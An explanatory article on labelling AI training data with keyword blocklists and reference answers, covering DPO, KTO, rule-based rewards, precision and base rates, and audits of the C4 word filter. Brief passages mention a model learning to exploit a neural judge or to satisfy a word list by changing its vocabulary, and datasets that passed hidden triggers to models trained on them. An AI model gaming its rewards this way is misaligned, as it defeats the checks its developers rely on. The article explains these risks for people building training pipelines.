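# Labelling AI training data as desirable or undesirable with keywords and reference examples

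## What an automatic label does in training

A language model learns to write by imitating text, and its developers have to decide which text it should imitate and which it should avoid. They cannot read it all, because a single training set may hold hundreds of millions of web pages and a model in training can write millions of answers. They therefore use labelling rules, which are fixed procedures that mark a text as desirable or undesirable without a person reading it. A keyword rule labels a text by whether, or how often, it contains listed words or patterns. A reference rule labels a text by how closely it matches a reference answer, an example or a body of text.

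Suppose a developer asks a model for the boiling point of water at sea level, in degrees Celsius, and collects five outputs that may go into training. The keyword rule marks an output undesirable if it contains "sorry" or "cannot", since those words often signal a refusal. The reference rule marks an output desirable if it contains the reference answer, "100", and undesirable otherwise.

| Output | A careful reader | Keyword rule | Reference rule |
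|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 degrees. | desirable | desirable | desirable |
| Sorry, I cannot answer that. | undesirable | undesirable | undesirable |
| Water boils at 90 degrees. | undesirable | desirable | undesirable |
| Sorry for the delay. It boils at 100 degrees. | desirable | undesirable | desirable |
| It boils at one hundred degrees. | desirable | desirable | undesirable |

The keyword rule rejects a correct answer because the answer opens with an apology. This is a false positive, an acceptable text that a filter flags as undesirable. The same rule passes the wrong answer, "90", which is a false negative, an undesirable text that the filter fails to flag. The reference rule catches "90" but rejects a correct answer that spells the number out. Adding "one hundred" as an accepted answer would fix this. The keyword rule has no similar fix for "90", because the sentence contains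 no objectionable wording.

### Documents and outputs

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. The documents are other people's writing and come without a prompt, so a label at this stage determines only whether, or how, a document enters the collection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They checked about 410 million documents against a blocklist of 6,178 terms whose presence counts against a text, and 91.58% passed with no further review.

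Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less text. Its labels usually apply to a prompt and an output together, because an output like "It boils at 100 degrees" is right if the prompt asks about water and wrong if it asks about ethanol. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) worked at both stages in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, in some runs after using a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, and then fine-tuned them on conversations and on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A labelling rule's mistakes also have different effects at the two stages. Labelling a web page wrongly doesn't change its text, but a model that writes its own training outputs can drift towards the kinds of output that the rule wrongly labels as desirable.

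### From label to training signal

The simplest way to handle a text labelled undesirable is to drop it. Tice and colleagues removed the 9.30% of the pretraining data that their blocklist flagged, then resampled the remaining documents to keep the total size constant. On questions that offered an AI system a good and a bad course of action, the model trained on the filtered data chose the bad one 31% of the time, compared with 45% without filtering. Deletion doesn't add examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, without any filtering, reduced the figure to 9%.

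Deleting text also removes whatever else a model could have learned from it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested filtering on small models of 124 million parameters, targeting offensive language, personal data, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Filtering reduced the unwanted text well, but on the personal-data and code tasks it also reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such loss in unrelated abilities, but their filter removed one narrow subject from a much larger collection.

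Korbak and colleagues preferred to keep the undesirable text and tag it. In their version of conditional training, a special "good" token goes before each sentence or line that scores above a threshold, and a "bad" token goes before the rest. The model learns to predict both the text and the tags. To generate text later, a user starts the model with the "good" token so that it continues in the manner of the text that carried that tag. For the language and personal-data tasks, the researchers also set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation so that the model couldn't print a tag mid-text, as Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains.

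The scores behind these tags came partly from fixed rules. A style checker found faults in the Python code, and pattern matching found email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, while a trained model picked out names. Offensive language was scored by a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to predict the label of a new text. For offensive language, conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the language model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly preserved its performance on other tasks. Filtering did better than conditional training at removing style faults from code.

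A third use is to put two outputs for the same prompt side by side, one preferred and one dispreferred. The usual method for training on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage of training. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to output y after prompt x, p₀(y|x) for the probability under the frozen copy, and

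s(x, y) = log [ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ]

for the change in log-probability since training began. With y₁ as the preferred output and y₂ as the dispreferred one, the DPO loss for a pair is

−log σ( β [ s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two outputs. A labelling rule can supply the pairs, provided that at least one output for the prompt passes and at least one fails. In the boiling-point example the reference rule passes two outputs and fails three, which makes six possible pairs. Two of the six set a correct answer in digits above the correct answer in words.

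### Training on the label itself

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does away with the pairing. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each training example is one prompt, one output and one label. The loss is

L = E[ λ_y − v(x, y) ]

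v(x, y) = λ_D · σ( β [ s(x, y) − z₀ ] ) if y is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ( β [ z₀ − s(x, y) ] ) if y is undesirable

E is the average over the training examples; x, y, s and σ mean the same as above. The developer sets the weights λ_D for desirable outputs and λ_U for undesirable ones, and λ_y is whichever applies to y. The constant β sets how quickly the value v levels off as s moves away from z₀. The reference point z₀ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and its frozen copy, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved overall. Computing it exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's output, averaging s over these mismatched pairs, and replacing the average with zero if it is negative.

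With β = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1, an output whose s equals z₀ has a loss of 0.5 whatever its label. If s rises to 10 above z₀, the loss falls to 0.27 for a desirable output and rises to 0.73 for an undesirable one, so training raises s for desirable outputs and lowers it for undesirable ones. Making every output more likely doesn't reduce the loss, because z₀ rises too, so the model has to learn what distinguishes desirable outputs from undesirable ones.

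Labelling rules seldom produce equal numbers of each label, and the weights can compensate. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing them so that the ratio of λ_D times the number of desirable examples to λ_U times the number of undesirable ones is between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable, and λ_U = 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. The software company Hugging Face recommends a slightly narrower range for the ratio, from 1 to 4/3, in its *KTO Trainer* documentation. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones, as with toxic language.

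The loss doesn't depend on where the label came from, and Hugging Face's software takes it as True or False. *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh's post announcing the method, proposed taking labels from business records, with "sale made" as desirable and "no sale made" as undesirable. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran unit tests on each function in a program and used pass or fail as the label. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained web-search agents with KTO and counted wrong answers, empty answers, timeouts and malformed tool calls as undesirable, along with faults that take more judgement to spot, such as unsupported conclusions. KTO gave a better model than DPO did with pairs made from the same pool of examples, but they point out that this compares two whole recipes,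 since the data took a different form in each.

Like KTO, Binary Classifier Optimization learns from single outputs. It treats β times s as the score of a classifier for distinguishing approved outputs from rejected ones. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares the two methods.

### Turning the label into a reward

In reinforcement learning, each output the model writes during training receives a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs that score higher. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used fixed rules to set the rewards for reasoning tasks (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). One rule rewarded correct final answers, which a program checked against the known answer or, for code, by running test cases. Another, with equal weight, rewarded outputs that put their reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on these rewards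 alone, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition. To stop a later model from mixing English and Chinese, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because the result was easier to read.

DeepSeek's training method scores each output by subtracting the average reward of all outputs for the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. The reference rule gives the boiling-point outputs rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the two outputs with "100" score +1.22 and the other three score −0.82. Training therefore discourages "It boils at one hundred degrees" as strongly as the refusal.

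### Precision, recall and the base rate

Whatever the labels are used for, precision and recall measure how well a rule finds undesirable text. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly undesirable, and recall is the share of truly undesirable texts that the rule flags. Two outputs in the table are truly undesirable. The keyword rule flags one of them and one other output, so its precision and recall are both 50%. The reference rule flags both of them and one other output, so its precision is 67% and its recall is 100%.

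Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are truly undesirable before any filtering. Call the base rate π, the recall r, and the false positive rate f, meaning the share of acceptable texts that the rule flags. Out of N texts, πN are undesirable and the rule flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are acceptable and the rule flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, N cancels:

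precision = rπ / ( rπ + f(1 − π) )

If 1% of the texts in a collection are undesirable, a rule with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of only about 16%. Out of 100,000 texts, 1,000 are undesirable, and the rule flags 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 acceptable texts, which is 4,950. That makes 5,900 flagged texts, of which 950 are undesirable.

Raising recall to 100% would bring precision to only 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would bring it to 66%. If 40% of the texts were undesirable, as in the boiling-point table, the original rule would reach 93%. Precision measured on a test set rich in undesirable text is therefore a poor guide to the same rule's precision on ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were ones they wanted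 to remove.

Low precision can be tolerable when the developer uses the labels only to drop documents and has more documents than it needs. It does more harm when the developer uses the labels to train a model to avoid some of its own answers.

### Why rules survive

Language models can now judge text, often better than a list of words can. Cost is the most obvious reason to keep using rules, though it depends on the size of the job. Human reading is expensive even on a small scale. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates that finding 1,000 examples of something with a 1% base rate costs about €20,833, assuming a person paid €25 an hour screens 100,000 texts at half a minute each. A language model can do such work for very little. GPT-5 made 143,933 short classifications for about $104 in the linguistics study *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025).

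Labelling pretraining data with a large model can be expensive because the collections are so big. O'Brien and colleagues' main collection had about 500 billion tokens. At the linguistics study's price of $1.25 per million input tokens, having GPT-5 read it once would cost about $625,000, more than the $476,000 computing contract that covered all their pretraining runs. Their own pipeline searched for strings on ordinary processors and sent only the flagged documents to a small classifier. The most expensive version, including preparation of the classifier, added 0.83% to the training computation. Using a smaller model as the judge also reduces the cost. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a model annotated a full pretraining collection in about three days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the same annotations can be used to train models of any size.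 For rewards, a rule can eliminate the cost of outside models. *Vision-Zero* (2025), a method that trains models on images through games, lists its labelling cost as zero for that reason.

Speed matters most when the label is a reward, because training can't continue without it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs. Labelling them at the linguistics study's pace of roughly 2,450 classifications an hour would take about three months. Running many requests at once would shorten that but require more hardware. A program that compares two numbers takes negligible time.

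Rules also give the same text the same label every time, while a language model's verdict can change with details that should not matter. When DeepSeek used a model to compare pairs of answers, it ran each comparison four times, shuffled the order of the answers because position could affect the verdict, and averaged the results.

Where a fixed check fits the task closely, it can also be more accurate than a model. Nechnech and colleagues replaced their unit tests with the verdicts of GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. The verdicts agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the functions that failed but on only 52.2% of those that passed, and a model trained on them wrote worse code than one trained on the test results. A stronger judge might close that gap. DeepSeek also worried that a model in training would learn to exploit a neural-network judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends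 rules wherever they apply, arguing that they resist manipulation. That argument holds for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but much less for a list of words, which a model can satisfy by changing its vocabulary. DeepSeek used a reward model for creative writing and other tasks with no definite answer.

People can inspect a rule before they use it. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of 100 terms from their blocklist, including "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly." Two listed terms were enough to flag a document, so a biologist reading the sample could predict before training that the list would flag a good deal of ordinary medical research.

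## Writing a keyword rule

A keyword rule needs a list of terms, a way to find them in a text, and a condition that determines the label from the matches. Adding a term to a blocklist never lowers recall, because the rule still flags everything it flagged before. The new term raises precision only if the newly flagged texts are undesirable more often than those already flagged. Requiring more evidence before flagging a text can't raise recall and often lowers it, but usually improves precision.

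### Terms written by hand

The most direct way to get terms is to have someone who knows the subject list them. Tice and colleagues wrote their blocklist this way, adding terms that tend to appear alongside talk of AI turning against people, such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The list has 685 terms in nine categories.

| Category | Terms | Examples | What flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
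| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | any one term |
| Fictional AI characters | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | any one term |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | any one term |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | any one term |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot | a term plus one from any row below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, deceives | a term plus an intelligent entity |
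| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | a term plus an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | a term plus an intelligent entity |
| Extinction risk | 33 | existential risk, extinction | a term plus an intelligent entity |

The two halves of a pair can be anywhere in the document, however far apart.

Tice and colleagues tested the list on 529 documents they had labelled, 230 of which showed AI systems or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They wanted it to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. It flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data and 7.88% of the higher-quality text used at the end of pretraining. Since the 230 documents guided the list's design, recall is probably somewhat lower on new documents.

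Tice and colleagues knowingly sacrificed precision, which they did not report for the training data. Much of what the list removed was ordinary writing about science, software, biology, ecology, the military and government. The table shows how this happens. "Transformer" on its own flags a page about electrical equipment, and "robot" with "kills" flags a page about a machine that kills weeds. The 20 most frequent triggers included "agents" with "risk" and "MI" with "risk". Insurance agents often write about risk, and MI is medical shorthand for a heart attack. The removed documents included a news report on a public meeting about military AI ethics, and a podcast transcript that contained an advert for a networking course and a guest imagining a war with a rival human-like species.

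Filtering alone reduced bad choices from 45% to 31% on questions based on articles about AI safety, and from 40% to 22% on 1,503 questions based on a textbook. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned models chose the bad action on 34% of the article questions without filtering and 28% with it. Average performance on seven tests of general ability went from 0.49 to 0.48, although the score for handling individual characters in words dropped from 0.33 to 0.28. Filtering added little to the effect of the synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. Before fine-tuning, the rate of bad choices on the article questions was 4% with both and 9% with the documents alone, but this difference mostly disappeared after fine-tuning.

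The false positives did little visible damage, but they make the result harder to interpret. The filter removed neutral writing about AI as well as hostile writing, and the experiment can't separate the effects of removing each. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and consider the rule unsuitable for production use.

### Borrowed lists and labelled text

Developers can start a keyword rule for obscene or sexual text from a published list, such as the "Dirty, Naughty" word list, but these lists usually need pruning. For *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), a multilingual training collection, the developers gathered existing lists in each language and asked native speakers to keep only words associated with pornography and "systematically used in a sexual context". This protects medical and everyday writing from being mislabelled, but misses pornographic pages that use only ambiguous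 words.

Translating a list is riskier. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which built a translation model for about 200 languages, drafted nearly all of its lists of toxic terms by translating from English, mostly American English. Some entries had no equivalent, and translators were tempted to supply one anyway. They could also easily miss insults that have no English counterpart. On a test set of online comments, the English list caught 71% of the toxic ones, while lists for other languages caught 23% on average. Some of that gap may come from the test, because the non-English comments were machine translations, which can soften or lose an insult.

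If labelled examples are available, a short program can extract the list from them. *UniParma at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), an entry in a competition to mark the toxic words in comments, calculated a toxicity ratio for each word:

toxicity ratio = times the word was labelled toxic / times the word occurred

The program kept words whose ratio and frequency both exceeded set minimums. A higher minimum ratio favours precision. A higher minimum frequency excludes words that have a high ratio by chance, but it also excludes rare slurs. The program had fewer than 80 lines and performed nearly as well as a neural network with millions of parameters.

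Such a list reflects what the people who labelled the examples considered toxic. "Stupid" was the most frequent toxic word in the competition data. But in *MuTox* (2024), a collection of speech recordings with toxicity labels, "stupid" and "fool" were among the worst terms on an existing list because they matched often with very low precision. Native speakers possibly found them too mild to count as toxic.

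A language model can also extract terms from text that nobody has labelled word by word. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to pull technical terms out of scientific papers for their biology blocklist, and told it to skip words such as "lockdown" that the Covid-19 pandemic had made common. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) instead used statistics to expand lists of subject words, with measures such as pointwise mutual information, which is high when a word and a subject occur together more often than by chance. The researchers then dropped very common words and checked the rest by hand. They were studying how models distribute attention, but the same steps would produce a draft blocklist.

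### Ranking terms by how well they separate bad from good

A word can be common in undesirable text simply because it is common everywhere, so terms should be ranked by how much more common they are in undesirable text than in desirable text. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, used this idea in a system that screens students' questions to educational chatbots. The system screens live questions, but a developer could build a filter for training data in the same way.

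They began with about 20,000 harmful keywords and variants. For each term w, let U be the number of unsafe examples that contain it and U′ the number that don't, and let V and V′ be the same counts for safe examples. The score is a smoothed odds ratio:

S(w) = [ (U + α) / (U′ + α) ] / [ (V + α) / (V′ + α) ]

The constant α, typically 1, prevents division by zero and limits the scores of rare terms. Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe examples, and a term appears in 40 of the unsafe ones and 1 of the safe ones. Its score is (41/961) / (2/1,000), or about 21. A term that appears in 3 unsafe examples and no safe ones would have an infinite score without α. With α = 1, its score is about 4, so it ranks below the first term, which has more evidence.

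Fei and colleagues compared lists made from the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the ranking. The top 5%, about 1,000 of the 20,000 terms, had the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and is high only when both are. Experts then removed noisy terms and added dangerous ones that the ranking had missed, drawing partly on experience with the live system. The final list had 350 terms. The other terms stayed in use for a later check, after a classifier had assessed the context. Not every developer can prune so freely, because Chinese requirements set a minimum size for some keyword lists.

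The terms "having sex", "hate speech" and "commit crimes" can all score highly, but students also use them in reasonable questions. Fei and colleagues' examples include questions about the difference between free speech and hate speech, and about the legal consequences teenagers face if they commit crimes. Blocking such questions would defeat the purpose of an educational chatbot, so the reviewers removed terms that caused many false positives or gave them less weight.

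The score ignores the base rate. The invented term above has a precision of 98% in its balanced sample, but only 29% if 1% of real questions are unsafe. The score also depends on which safe examples the developer collected. If those examples include very few questions about sex education, "having sex" will look like a much stronger warning sign than it is.

### Finding the terms in a text

Most rules first convert everything to lower case, so that "Casino" at the start of a sentence matches "casino" on the list. This improves recall but merges words that differ only in their capitals. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 keywords for finding cybersecurity questions in fine-tuning data. The list included "APT", an abbreviation for a type of hacking group, which in lower case is also the ordinary word "apt". The developers dropped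 17 terms that matched too much, including "APT", "DOS", "policy" and "secure". They also used patterns to find identifiers with a fixed format, such as the catalogue numbers of known software flaws. These seldom occur by accident, so a match is strong evidence of the topic.

The next choice is whether to match whole words or substrings, which are any run of characters inside a word. In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because its profanity filter matched an obscene word inside the town's name. Programmers now call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. Matching whole words prevents it. The *No Language Left Behind* detector, for example, doesn't match "ass" in "bass". But whole-word matching also misses compounds and words that a writer has deliberately run together. A developer who needs to catch those can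 keep substring matching and add a list of harmless words for the rule to ignore.

With whole-word matching, a rule that lists "gamble" misses "gambling" unless the list contains both or the program reduces words to a common stem. English has few forms per word, but many languages have far more. The Czech list in *No Language Left Behind* has 2,534 entries and the Polish list 2,004, while the shortest list has 36. Cutting a term to its stem and accepting any ending shortens the list, but the stem has to be long enough to exclude unrelated words. "Bet" with any ending matches "better" and "between" as well as "betting".

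A keyword rule can miss words that people misspell by accident or disguise on purpose. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) identifies spelling variants and missing word forms as weaknesses of string matching. One remedy is to accept any word within a small edit distance of a listed term, where the distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace. If the listed term is "casino", a distance of one catches "cas1no" but also wrongly catches "Cassino", the name of an Italian town.

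Matching by sound has the same drawback. Chinese writers often disguise an insult by using characters with a similar pronunciation. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) gives the example of 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"), which social media users more often write as 辣鸡 (là jī, "spicy chicken"). Its method compares each run of characters with listed words of the same length and counts a match if every character sounds like its counterpart. It misses few disguised words, but it also matches the harmless 干净 (gān jìng, "clean") with 杠精 (gàng jīng, "troll"), so a second stage has to filter the matches. In 2008 a public wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name because its filter matched the sound of the first syllable to a swear word.

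Chinese is also difficult to search for keywords because it has no spaces between words. For Chinese, Burmese and a few other languages, *No Language Left Behind* used a program called SentencePiece to split both the text and the listed terms into pieces. If the program divides a sentence in the wrong place, the rule can miss a listed word or find one that isn't there. The team thought poor splitting might partly explain the low scores for Hindi, Kannada and Telugu. A list also finds very little in a language it doesn't cover. The developers of the cybersecurity list noticed that their English keywords were missing non-English questions, so they excluded those questions to avoid distorting their estimates.

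### Turning matches into a label

Suppose a developer wants to remove gambling adverts, and the blocklist contains "casino", "jackpot", "roulette" and "free spins". A local newspaper prints this item:

*The old casino on Mill Street will reopen in May as a library. The council bought the casino last year, and volunteers painted the rooms.*

It has 25 words and two hits, both on the same term. A real advert might be shorter. *Sign up tonight and claim your free spins* has eight words and one hit. In the weighted version of the rule, "free spins" counts 3, the other terms count 1, and each term counts only once per text.

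| Rule: flag the text if it has | News item (acceptable) | Advert (undesirable) |
|---|---|---|
| at least one hit | flagged | flagged |
| at least two different terms | passes | passes |
| more than 50 hits per thousand words | flagged (80) | flagged (125) |
| a total weight of at least 3 | passes (1) | flagged (3) |

Only the weighted rule labels both texts correctly, because its weights suit the example. On real data, each version has its own weaknesses.

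Flagging on a single hit gives the highest recall of the four, as long as every listed term can trigger it. It suits a developer who would rather lose good text than keep bad text. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a method in which a model answers with instructions to hold a chosen trait. A keyword filter and then a language model judge remove every answer that mentions or hints at the trait. Earlier researchers had used this method to make 39 datasets that still passed on attitudes or hidden triggers to the models trained on them. So removing every mention of a subject doesn't guarantee that the remaining text won't influence how a model treats that subject.

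The single-hit rule is also more likely to wrongly flag long documents. Suppose each word of harmless text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a stray hit, independently of the others. A 200-word text then has a 2% chance of being flagged, and a 5,000-word text has a 39% chance. Requiring two different terms reduces the problem, since a single ambiguous word is no longer enough to flag a text, even if it is repeated. *No Language Left Behind* measured the effect of this requirement on English comments, 13.8% of which were toxic.

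| Rule | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more listed terms | 71.4% | 62.8% | 6.6% |
| Two or more different terms | 19.7% | 88.1% | 0.4% |

The second rule wrongly flags far fewer comments but misses four in five toxic ones. If 1% of comments were toxic, precision would be about 10% for the one-term rule and 33% for the two-term rule. The team preferred precision when filtering its translation data because it wanted the model to translate offensive language faithfully. It aimed to remove only sentence pairs in which one side was clearly more toxic than the other. Tice and colleagues' paired categories are a looser version of the two-term rule and still catch a lot of harmless text, because a long document can easily contain "robot" in one paragraph and "dangerous" in another.

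Counting hits per thousand words corrects directly for document length. This helps distinguish a pornographic page, which repeats the listed words often, from a long encyclopaedia article that uses them a few times. The ROOTS developers removed documents whose share of listed words was too high, which came to about 1% of the documents in each language. *Sailor* (2024), a family of language models for South-East Asia, used a separate list and cut-off for each language. Separate cut-offs make sense because the same content takes more words in some languages than in others, and because the lists differ in length.

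Density works poorly for very short and very long texts. In a very short text, one hit is enough to exceed almost any cut-off, as in the library example. In a very long one, thousands of innocent words can keep the density below the cut-off even if a whole paragraph is objectionable. In the cybersecurity report, matching questions in OpenOrca, a fine-tuning collection, averaged 1.4 hits and a density of 0.8%, while those in Alpaca, another collection, averaged 1.2 hits and a density of 14.43%. A cut-off of 5% would therefore tend to flag the Alpaca questions and pass the OpenOrca ones, though both contain about the same number of hits. If a collection's texts vary widely in length, a developer can combine a density cut-off with a minimum number of hits, or measure density one paragraph at a time.

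Weights are useful when some terms are much better evidence than others, as they were in *MuTox*. Of the 110 English terms that matched anything, only 59 had a precision above 40%. Variants of two strong swear words exceeded 80% and accounted for a considerable share of the toxic speech that the list found. Slurs were precise but rare. Giving these terms the same weight as "stupid" ignores the difference in precision. Low weights for ambiguous terms let them count when several occur together, which preserves more recall than deleting them.

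The logarithm of Fei and colleagues' odds ratio would be a natural weight. Adding the logarithms multiplies the odds ratios, which is correct only if the terms occur independently. "Casino" and "jackpot" often occur together, so the second adds less evidence than its weight implies. Estimating the weights also requires labelled examples of both kinds of text, and a developer who has enough examples can train a classifier instead.

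## Filtering sexually explicit text out of training data

Engineers at the stock photo company Shutterstock created the best-known blocklist for sexual text, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, to keep obscene words out of the site's search suggestions and recommendations. The list covers 28 languages, and the engineers chose its entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question suits search suggestions because wrongly blocking a word does little harm. If the site never suggests "nude", a customer can still type the word and see the pictures.

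In 2019, engineers at Google used Shutterstock's English list to filter training data for a language model called T5. The data came from Common Crawl, a public archive that produces about 20 terabytes of web text a month. Much of that text was menus, error messages and gibberish, so the engineers wrote a set of simple filters, which they described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. They also dropped every page that contained any word on the list, even if the word was used harmlessly. About 750 gigabytes of text remained, which they named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4.

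C4's creators chose a public list largely because it was quick to apply and left the judgement to the people who wrote it, rather than for its quality. One of them, interviewed for *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (Orr, 2023), said that none of the nine engineers on the project was "the dataset person". The team was reluctant to decide for itself what counts as good web content, and Google would not have let it publish its own exclusion list. The interviewee called the public list "the best bad option". The team had half expected it to remove text by and about marginalised groups, though nobody intended that.

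### What the list removed from C4

Google released the code for C4 but not the data, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published the data in three versions, so anyone could see what each stage of filtering had removed.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before the other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
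| Every filter except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Every filter (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The last two rows differ only in whether the list was applied. The list removed 7.6% of pages (30 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion). The average removed page had about 1,400 tokens, while the average surviving page had about 430. Rules that remove a page for a single listed word tend to flag long pages. T5's developers also built its English vocabulary from the filtered text, so the model has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

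Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 50 groups by their most distinctive words. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other groups contained hate speech, which the list also targets, but there were also groups about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, video games and baby care. The 31% is only a rough estimate of the list's precision on sexual text, since the algorithm could have put some sexual pages into other groups.

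Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 patterns of words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each one they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the word and removal, which is equivalent to

PMI = log [ P(removed, given that the page has the word) / P(removed) ]

A score above zero means that the list removed pages with the word more often than average. "Lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual" had the highest scores, well above the words for racial and ethnic groups. The scores don't show how many of the removed pages were acceptable, so the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was labelled correctly,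 and part of the high score probably comes from pornographic sites that use these words as categories.

The largest differences were between dialects of English. Dodge and colleagues estimated the most likely dialect of each page with an existing statistical model, built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
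| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

One cause is that the list contains a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without hostility. The removal rates need careful interpretation, because a model built from tweets may misclassify web pages and because the rates combine explicit pages with acceptable ones. The list was only part of the reason that these dialects are scarce in C4. African American English made up 0.07% of the surviving pages, and would have made up only about 0.11% if the list had removed no pages in that dialect.

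Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text. They argued that a model trained on the filtered text would perform poorly on text by and about the people whose writing the list had removed.

### Innocent words and polite adverts

Many words on keyword lists also have an innocent meaning. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, prepared old books and newspapers for training and found "bitch" many times in one set of newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or another animal. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose developer removed every document containing any word on a list printed in the appendix. The list includes "zak", an insult that is also the everyday word for a bag or a pocket. The developer knew the list was too strict, but was continuing the training of an existing model and put clean text ahead of quantity.

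The C4 rule also removes educational text that uses a listed word unambiguously. A page about sex education uses "sex" in exactly the sense the Shutterstock engineers had in mind, and because the word is on the list, the rule removes any such page that contains it. It also removes court reports on sex offences and clinics' advice on safe sex.

A newer audit has examples of both kinds of error. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran the Shutterstock list and three other filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. They gave 500 sentences to two linguistics students, who would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the filters' precision on ordinary text isn't necessarily 11.5%. Two readers are also very few for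 a matter of taste. But some flagged sentences were plainly harmless, such as one from a piece of music criticism about how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman "singing aggressively about sexual gratification".

All four filters passed an advert for webcam performers that promised "the endless possibilities of interactive pleasure" and one for "call girls in Hyderabad" that praised the women's professionalism and service. Both adverts use ordinary marketing language. The students' notes show how unsettled the criteria for removal are. They supported removing the webcam advert because it treats sex workers as objects, but keeping the other because, as one wrote, sex workers "could feel unrepresented" without it.

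C4 still contained a good deal of what the list was meant to remove. Orr reports that *The Washington Post* found a considerable amount of pornographic text in it, along with more than 72,000 instances of "swastika", a word on the list. Shutterstock accepts additions to the list, so someone may have added the word after Google ran the filter.

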